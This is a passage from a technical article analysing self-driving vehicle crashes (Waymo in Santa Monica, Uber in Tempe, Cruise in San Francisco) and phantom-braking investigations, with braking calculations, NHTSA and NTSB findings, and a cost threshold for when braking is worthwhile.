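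Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The figure comes from a model of how quickly a human would respond to the conflict. If the taxi and the human driver both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the taxi would have to start braking about 0.3 seconds sooner to hit her at 6 mph instead of 14, whatever the distance. That would be a real benefit, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the comparison uses the same approach speed for both drivers.

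### Was the approach speed the real decision?

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, objects to that comparison. He argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before any child was visible. In his view, children appearing from between vehicles are an ordinary part of school drop-off, and a model that starts when the child appears leaves out the decision about how fast to approach. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. He also suggested that a careful driver might have taken another route.

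The formula can show how much the approach speed might have mattered. If the taxi braked at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have travelled 2.3 metres during the delay and 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, so the girl would have become visible about 5.9 metres ahead. The table keeps that distance fixed and varies the speed. The last column uses a delay of 0.6 seconds, which reproduces Waymo's 14 mph for the human driver with the other assumptions unchanged.

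| Approach speed | Delay of 0.3 s | Delay of 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops 3.1 m short | Stops 1.8 m short |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.2 m short | Stops 0.6 m short |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.7 m short | Impact at 10 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops 0.1 m short | Impact at 12 mph |
| 17 mph | Impact at 6 mph | Impact at 14 mph |
| 20 mph | Impact at 13 mph | Impact at 19 mph |
| 25 mph | Impact at 21 mph | Impact at 25 mph |

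The taxi would have stopped short of her if it had approached at about 16 mph. The slower-reacting human would have stopped in time from speeds up to about 13 mph. A driver who took twice as long to respond could therefore have avoided the collision by approaching 4 mph more slowly. This calculation is an illustration that depends on its assumptions, not a finding about the crash.

The assumed delay has little effect on the 16 mph result, because changing it also changes the distance inferred from Waymo's speeds. At the same braking strength, delays between zero and one second give a limit between 15.9 and 16.4 mph. The result depends much more on Waymo's figure for the impact speed. If the taxi was moving at 3 mph at contact, the limit would be about 16.7 mph or slightly higher.

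Keeping the distance fixed is also a simplification. If the taxi had been driving more slowly for several seconds, it would probably have been further back when the girl stepped out, which would have given it more room and her more time to cross. The calculation can't show what would have happened if the taxi had taken another route or if she had crossed at a different moment because the car was slower.

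The numbers support Koopman's point that approach speed can matter as much as reaction time, but they don't show that 17 mph was careless. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, and in the table, a taxi driving at that speed with the same delay has an impact speed of 21 mph. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, likewise said that a higher speed would have made the collision much more severe. He added that Waymo's vehicles follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers.

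The taxi was driving below the limit, but that does not show it had slowed because of the children or the queue, since it had just turned at a junction and may still have been speeding up. To judge how cautious it was, we would need to know what speed the planner was aiming for and whether the queue affected that choice. To compare it fairly with humans, we would also need data on how fast careful drivers pass such queues at drop-off time.

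According to the NTSB, a 15-mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of collision. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the taxi was probably exceeding that limit moments earlier. This is possible, but the published figures are also consistent with the taxi obeying the limit. If the taxi was 5.9 metres from the impact point when the girl appeared, it had travelled about six metres since leaving the zone. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph over that distance by accelerating gently, at about 1 metre per second squared.

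NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, could help settle these questions. The agency opened this preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. It is examining whether the taxi was appropriately cautious near a school during drop-off hours, given the young pedestrians around it. It is also examining the system's intended behaviour in and near school zones, its adherence to speed limits and its response after the impact. A finding that the system detected the girl promptly would therefore resolve only part of the investigation.

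NHTSA also asked for evidence that could replace the assumptions in the calculation. In questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, it requested video from the 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the system's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and the taxi's speed and acceleration. It also asked how the vehicles identify school zones and how they detect and classify children and groups of children. With these records, investigators could compare the times at which the girl became visible, the system detected her, and the taxi began to slow. They could also check whether the planner had responded to the queue before she appeared.

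Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should share the video. She wants to know what the child was doing before emerging. If part of the child was visible over or between the vehicles, the system may have had more than the 5.9 metres of warning used in the calculation.

The NTSB is conducting its own investigation and had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate recall query into Waymo vehicles that had passed stopped school buses. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation that day but reported no findings from it.

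## When a detected pedestrian is misread or lost

In Santa Monica, the girl seems to have come into view only a short distance ahead of the taxi. In two earlier crashes, the vehicles had much more warning. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the Uber test vehicle fatally struck the woman 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman 38 seconds after first detecting her, then dragged her along the road. Both vehicles recorded what their software reported and did, so investigators could examine the detection of the pedestrian separately from the rules that determined the response.

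### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at close to the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary. It was dark, but the road had streetlights.

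The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Despite the darkness, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. She becomes visible in the forward cameras' recordings only about 2 seconds before impact.

The labels and predicted paths in the table come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The last column gives the deceleration required at each moment, calculated from the recorded speeds and distances.

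| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 s | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | 2.0 |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static | 2.5 |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | 2.8 to 3.9 |
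| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static | 4.0 |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | About 46 |

For the first three seconds, moderate braking would have been enough. The software did not brake because it did not predict that the woman would enter the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that path was no longer possible. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

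### Three rules that turned wrong labels into inaction

A wrong label does not necessarily cause a crash, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian in its path for a bicycle can still brake. In Tempe, the labels mattered because of how Uber's software used them to predict movement.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it had only one position and no movement to work from. This happened several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, as the woman's label kept changing. The simulated motorway attacks described earlier exploited a similar weakness by breaking a vehicle's track.

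Her movement was easy to measure. If the car hit her near the middle of its lane, she had walked about 9 metres since the first detection, at a brisk 1.6 metres per second. Two positions recorded a second apart would have shown her moving sideways, and a straight line through them would have led into the car's lane.

The software also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary, and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. A person walking towards the lane was therefore not considered an obstacle until she reached it. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted no movement because it never predicted movement for objects of unknown type. The loss of tracking history can't explain this, because the label stayed the same for that whole second.

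The software assigned a goal to each type of object it recognised. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. This is usually a good guess, but here it produced a predicted path parallel to the car's own. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified the woman as a bicycle. She moved about a metre and a half sideways in that second, but the software still predicted that she would continue up the left lane. Keeping the tracking history would therefore have corrected the prediction only if the software had also given it more weight than the assigned goal.

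Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's measured speed that she would cross, but only while it kept detecting her and labelling her as a pedestrian. It never gave the woman that label, so the rule about goals did not directly determine her predicted path. The NTSB nevertheless traces the missing label to the same omission in the design, which did not allow for people crossing mid-block. Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely met such people.

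### Action suppression

When the software placed the woman in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, above Uber's automated braking limit of 7. The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required exceeding that limit or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a rate called *jerk*).

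In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a process called *action suppression*. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. Designers of any automatic braking system have to weigh that risk against the danger of braking too late.

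When the hold ended, the software checked whether braking within both limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe.

This sequence was flawed because the hold almost guaranteed that the car would not brake hard for a real obstacle that stayed in its way. Required deceleration rises as the distance shrinks, so if avoiding a person in the road required more than 7 metres per second squared when the hold began, it would require even more a second later unless she had moved. At the speed in Tempe, the car also travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the hold.

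When the hold ended 0.2 seconds before impact, the alert sounded. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun.

Immediate braking probably would not have stopped the car in time, but it could have made the impact much less severe. If the brakes had begun to act at 1.2 seconds and built up to 7 metres per second squared at the old jerk limit, the car would have hit her at about 31 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. On Tefft's risk curve, the risk of death is just under 10 per cent at 22 mph, compared with somewhat under 50 per cent at 39 mph. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes and the chance that a slower car would have let her walk clear.

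The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have made that difference, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not rank their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, with its emergency braking acting 1.4 seconds before impact. The car slowed enough for her to get past in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

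### The operator and the changes at Uber

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

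It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in late 2017. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The operator's distraction is connected to the braking rules because Uber relied on the operator in the emergencies in which those rules restricted the software's braking.

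Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had changed most of the rules that had failed. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard to soften a crash it could not avoid. It also solved the radar conflict, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car.

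In a simulation of the Tempe crash that Uber ran itself, software from September 2018 labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her. Because the newer software labelled her correctly, the simulation does not show how much the new rules would have helped if the labels had stayed wrong. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the hold, but its cars were then driving at up to 25 mph, where stopping takes less than a third of the distance it takes at 45 mph.

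### San Francisco: tracked, then lost

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a red light at Market Street in San Francisco. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently to signal to oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

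Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and filed a redacted version of its report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines and graphs in that filing into a single sequence. The main events are below, timed from the Cruise car's first contact with the woman.

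| Time | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 s | Tracking becomes intermittent | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m short of the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
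| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 s | It comes to a stop | 0 mph |
| +1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 mph |

Until the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car detected the woman, labelled her as a pedestrian and tracked her correctly. The *perception error* came afterwards. As she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and onto its roof, the software lost and regained her several times, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. She was then lying face down, so close to the Cruise car that only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane, was still visible to its lidars.

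The car braked because its software detected that something occupied the space ahead, even though it had no reliable track of a person there. Unlabeled obstacle data can provide this kind of backup, but here the car braked so late that it slowed by only half a mile per hour before contact.

The *wrong inference* was about where the car had hit the woman. Cruise's collision software inferred the point of contact from the struck object's track just before the impact. That track did not match her real position, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. According to Exponent, losing the pedestrian label did not affect this stage, because the collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user.

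The car's next manoeuvre resulted from the software classifying the collision as a side impact. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side impact, the software required the car to stop in the outermost lane, clear of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place. After being stationary for about a twentieth of a second, the car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres).

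Throughout those seconds, a camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. One wheel began to slip as her body resisted the car's movement. The growing mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggered a fault response, which stopped the car without it having identified a person underneath. Koopman notes from the investigators' account that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over.

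### Could the Cruise car have avoided hitting her?

Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable", and counted the Cruise car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor. Cruise was less cautious on its blog, where it wrote that the car "unavoidably struck" her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* was also less cautious, reporting that Exponent had found the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

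Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by requesting braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman correctly concludes that the laws of physics did not rule out stopping, but a car that waited for her to land would have had no time to detect her and compute a response. Braking between her landing and 0.25 seconds before contact would still have reduced the impact.

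His case is much stronger if the response starts when the Nissan hits her. The Cruise car's cameras recorded that collision 2.9 seconds before the car itself hit her, which leaves about 2.1 seconds before Exponent's deadline. If the car had started braking one second after the Nissan's impact, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it short of her. Exponent accepts in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with its own deadline, although the redacted pages may contain an explanation.

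Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who responded to the Nissan's impact in 2 seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before contact, barely meeting the same deadline, and anyone much slower would have been too late. The conclusion is reasonable for most drivers who began to react at that point. But it sets a low standard for an automated car, because companies promote these vehicles partly on their fast reactions.

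Koopman's broader objection, as in the Santa Monica case, is that the car should have been driving more cautiously before the Nissan hit anyone. The Cruise car sped up by about 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. But 4.8 seconds before contact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planner did not account for this because it checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own. Koopman considers a pedestrian stuck in traffic a few feet away a reason for caution in itself. She might, for example, have seen the Nissan and run back across the Cruise car's lane.

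He adds that accelerating towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk is inconsistent with California's traffic code. The code requires drivers in that situation to take due care and to reduce speed or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Whether the car broke this rule is debatable, because it allows actions other than slowing down.

The effect of a slower approach is easier to estimate. Suppose the car had stopped accelerating when the woman left its lane and stayed at 13.5 mph, and the Nissan's driver had behaved the same way. When she landed in front of the car, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of contact instead of 6.55. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have had about 1.7 seconds to respond, instead of about 0.2 seconds at its actual speed and distance.

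Koopman worked with hindsight and from the same redacted filing as everyone else outside Cruise. Slowing for every pedestrian in a neighbouring lane would also have drawbacks in ordinary traffic. Still, his argument requires only that the car slow down because a person was standing in front of moving traffic nearby, and its software already had the positions and predicted paths to establish that. The car did not need to foresee that the Nissan would throw the woman into its lane, which hardly anyone would expect.

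### The recall and the aftermath

The recall addressed the dragging, not the first impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to NHTSA on 2 November, covered the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems. According to the report, the software could make a car pull over when it should stay put, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

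Cruise estimated that the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles. If such crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles is about 39 per cent at a rate of one per 10 million miles and 5 per cent at one per 100 million. The San Francisco crash is compatible with Cruise's range and fits the more frequent end better, but a single crash is too little evidence to conclude much more.

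Koopman goes further than the recall, arguing that a car that hits an unidentified object should wait for remote staff to assess the situation. He says it should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. Waiting could leave the car blocking a lane. San Francisco officials and residents had already criticised Cruise for cars that stopped and obstructed traffic, and he suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved on quickly.

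Cruise's conduct after the crash caused a separate crisis. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that staff who met regulators the next day did not mention the dragging. The staff relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The firm found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof of an intent to mislead. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Chief executive Kyle Vogt then resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

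### Rules for uncertain information

Better perception might have prevented the death in Tempe and the dragging in San Francisco. A steady pedestrian label would have let Uber's software predict a mid-block crossing, and a sensor with a clear view of the road just ahead of the bumper could have let Cruise's software locate the woman in front of the car. But different rules would have led to safer decisions even with the perception the two systems had.

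In both cars, the software treated uncertain information as certain. Uber's software classed an object of unknown type as stationary, although the object's positions showed that it was moving. Cruise's software had lost and regained track of a pedestrian several times in two seconds, yet it used her last recorded position to determine where the car had hit her. The software then selected a response that was safe only if that position was correct.

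The perception system can instead pass its uncertainty about an object's label on to the planner, rather than choosing one label. The ROS format, for example, can describe an object as 50 per cent likely to be a bicycle and 40 per cent likely to be a pedestrian. The object's measured movement stays valid whichever label is correct. The planner can then prepare for the more dangerous possibility before the label is certain.

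For a car that has just hit someone and stopped, staying put is fairly clearly the more cautious choice, since moving by mistake can maim or kill a person, while staying by mistake only blocks a lane for some minutes. If moving by mistake is, say, 10,000 times as harmful, the car should stay put unless the probability that someone is trapped is below about 1 in 10,000. A doubtful track from the last moments before impact is too unreliable to establish that the probability is that low.

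At 45 mph, caution is harder to define because sudden braking can also cause harm. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not report how many of these rear-end crashes followed unnecessary braking, but they show why Uber's engineers worried about cars braking hard for things that weren't there.

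## Phantom braking and the choice of when to brake

Uber's engineers had good reason to worry about unnecessary braking, although action suppression was a poor remedy. A vehicle that brakes on weak evidence will stop for more real people, but it will also slow for shadows, signs and reflections, and a motorcyclist close behind may not be able to stop in time. Phantom braking can begin with a false detection, or with a correct detection followed by a mistaken prediction that the road user will do something dangerous.

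### How false obstacles arise

A camera records only brightness and colour, so a detector has to infer solid objects from patterns in the image. A bridge can cast a sharp-edged dark shadow across the lane, and a neural network may respond to it as it would to the dark underside of a vehicle. The shadow stays in view as the car approaches, so the error can last for many frames.

Shadows do not affect radar, but many car radars measure height poorly or not at all. A sign gantry, a bridge and a stopped lorry are all stationary, so the radar measures the same closing speed for each. At a distance of 100 metres, a gantry 5 metres higher than the radar is 2.9 degrees above the horizontal. If the radar beam reaches 5 degrees upwards, the gantry returns an echo until the car is about 57 metres away. Without a height measurement, the software can mistake that echo for a vehicle stopped in the lane.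 A steel plate over roadworks can cause a similar mistake, because its edges may return a strong echo even though the car can safely drive over it.

Software can remove many of these false obstacles by ignoring stationary radar echoes unless a camera confirms them, but then the radar cannot help detect a stopped car or standing person that the camera misses.

Radio waves can also bounce off a wall or metal fence on their way back from a person. This echo travels farther, so the radar may report a second person behind the wall, like a mirror image. If the real person is walking away from the road towards the wall, the mirror image moves towards the road.

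Sometimes the object is real but the software misjudges where it is. A camera can estimate a pedestrian's distance from how far below the horizon her feet appear. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and she is 40 metres away, her feet are 2 degrees below the horizon. If a bump tilts the car's nose up by 1 degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimate drops to about 27 metres. At 50 km/h, this error raises the calculated deceleration needed to stop before reaching her from 2.4 to 3.6 metres per second squared.

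Sideways errors in position can make the software treat a bystander as an obstacle. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the lane 30 metres ahead is about 4.5 metres to one side of where the car would be if it went straight. If the software predicts that the car will go straight, the predicted path may run through someone standing safely on the pavement.

The software can also mispredict where people will go even when it has located them all correctly. Until the last step or two, a pedestrian who walks briskly to the kerb and stops there looks much like one who is about to cross. Braking for her may have been sensible even though no conflict followed, so whether it counts as phantom braking is a matter of judgement.

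Some false braking comes from faults that a better detector would not fix. In 2021, Tesla recalled more than 11,000 cars because a communication error could trigger a false collision warning and then automatic braking, InsideEVs reported.

### From a false obstacle to the brakes

A false obstacle passes through the detector, tracker and planner just as a real one does. The vehicle's response then depends on which function uses the information.

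Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h mistakes the gantry for a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead. Stopping within that distance requires a deceleration of 4.7 metres per second squared. Suppose also that *adaptive cruise control*, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, brakes at that rate until the echo disappears 1.6 seconds later. Ignoring the response delay, the car is then 57 metres from the gantry and has lost about 27 km/h (17 mph).

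An AEB function that acts only when the time to collision is under 1.5 seconds would not have intervened, because the time to collision stayed above 2.4 seconds. Cruise control has to react to more distant objects to slow the car comfortably, so it may react to false obstacles that vanish at closer range. AEB waits longer, but it may brake much harder when it acts on a false obstacle.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

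On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22002, into phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints over nine months and estimates that the investigation covers 416,000 cars. Owners reported that their cars braked suddenly at highway speed, often several times in one drive, with driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control switched on.

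NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. By then it covered 695,000 cars, and the agency had received 1,182 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Tesla's files contained 25,731 incidents. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, or about 37 for every 1,000 cars, although some cars may have had more than one.

In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds. That ranges from gentle braking, at an average of 1.5 metres per second squared (10 mph over three seconds), to braking close to the limit on a dry road, at 8.9 metres per second squared (20 mph in one second). Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions.

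The agency treated this braking as separate from AEB, which monitors the road whether or not cruise control is on and gives audible and visible warnings when it intervenes.

A brief slowdown often leaves the driver behind enough room. If a car at 65 mph loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind does not react during that time, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres. A car following one second behind starts with a gap of 29 metres, so its driver still has some time to slow down. If the car in front brakes hard to a complete stop, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 44 metres to avoid a collision.

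Many complaints described sunny conditions with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead in the lane. This is consistent with camera systems misclassifying shadows as obstacles, but the complaints record only what drivers noticed and don't show what the software detected.

NHTSA also found that Tesla's data partly aligned with the mid-2021 move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but it did not conclude that this change caused the braking. The timing is weak evidence because complaints also rose with publicity, including the 2021 recall over false collision warnings and the opening of the investigation. Comparing cars with and without radar on the same roads would be a better test, but the closing document contains no such comparison.

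In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked for the speed before and after each event, the average deceleration, any video, and the target the system had detected. It also asked for the peak deceleration and duration for 148 video clips already classed as false-positive slowdowns. These details could help identify the cause, for example by distinguishing a misread shadow from a wrong prediction about a car in the next lane. NHTSA did not publish them in the closing document.

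Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, partly to reduce unexpected braking. Reports of it later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The drop suggests the problem became much less common, although complaint counts also depend on how willing owners are to report it. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

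The falling number of complaints does not establish whether missed detections increased, because a system can reduce false braking by requiring stronger evidence of every obstacle, including real ones. NHTSA put that question to Tesla three days later in its request about poor visibility.

### False braking that led to crashes

Phantom braking contributed to crashes involving Cruise's robotaxis. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise car, with a safety driver on board, braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. A car may brake this way if its software predicts that the other road user will overtake and cut in. But braking brings the two closer together, so if the prediction is wrong, it can cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

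According to *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and determined that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of the crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and resulted in injury. NHTSA included events that met certain thresholds, such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the 7,632 events are not a count of phantom braking.

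In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly. Its recall report listed several possible causes: the software could react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead or mispredict the path of someone following closely, and the sensors could become less precise at such short range. Cruise had updated perception, prediction and planning to reduce the problem.

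Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, arguing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and it identified only eight collisions that might be related to this braking. A low overall rate is relevant, but it doesn't show that the remaining events were harmless or unavoidable. The danger depends on how often the car brakes unnecessarily when someone is close behind, which an average over all driving can hide.

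In April 2024, motorcycles hit two test vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after the vehicles braked. Both vehicles had safety drivers. According to Zoox's recall filing, the first vehicle was in Las Vegas on 24 April when it braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the second vehicle and moved across its lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the vehicle.

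In both cases, the road user was real. Claims Journal (2025) reported that one of the two faults in the recall involved a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk, where some caution is reasonable. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025) attributes four collisions partly to Zoox vehicles. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles, which it had already updated. It maintained that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the severity was low.

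False AEB activations have led to larger investigations. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) reviews 347 reports about Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. Of these, 24 involved a crash and 13 an alleged injury. One report mentioned a fatality, but the NHTSA document lists zero deaths. The reports are allegations, and NHTSA has not established that AEB caused each crash.

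Daimler stated that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and reduced speed by about 5 mph. Even if this is correct, a small typical loss of speed is weak evidence about the rarer activations that last longer or happen with another vehicle close behind.

In the truck investigation, three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance AEB system had similar failure rates, while another system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on the same truck models and years. This suggests that the choice of AEB system affected how often the trucks braked falsely. The comparison isn't conclusive, because trucks with different systems may have driven different routes or had owners who reported problems at different rates.

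NHTSA has investigated several other models. In 2024 it extended an investigation of Honda's CR-V and Accord after reports of 47 alleged crashes and 93 alleged injury incidents. A separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport covered 475 reports when NHTSA upgraded it in 2025. An earlier investigation of the Nissan Rogue followed more than 840 complaints (Claims Journal, 2019).

| Vehicles | Function that braked | Crashes | Latest step described |
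|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control and related features | None identified | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Cruise robotaxis | Automated driving system | 10 | Recall in August 2024 |
| Zoox vehicles | Automated driving system | 4 | Recall in March 2025 |
| Daimler trucks | AEB | 24 alleged | Engineering analysis opened in October 2025 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | AEB | 47 alleged | Engineering analysis opened in 2024 |
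| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 3 alleged | Engineering analysis opened in 2025 |
| Nissan Rogue | AEB | 14 alleged | Investigation reported in 2019 |

The crash counts do not show which systems are safer. The fleets differ in size and mileage, and NHTSA confirmed only for Cruise and Zoox that the system contributed to the crashes. Owners are also more likely to report false braking if it ends in a crash.

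### When braking is worth the risk

Designers can weigh false braking against missed pedestrians by assigning a cost to each. Let p be the probability that an obstacle is real. If the car brakes, it makes a mistake only when nothing is there, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does not brake, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking has the lower expected cost when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

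If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability of a real pedestrian is above about 1 per cent. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. When the possible harm is severe, the car should therefore brake even when there is probably no pedestrian.

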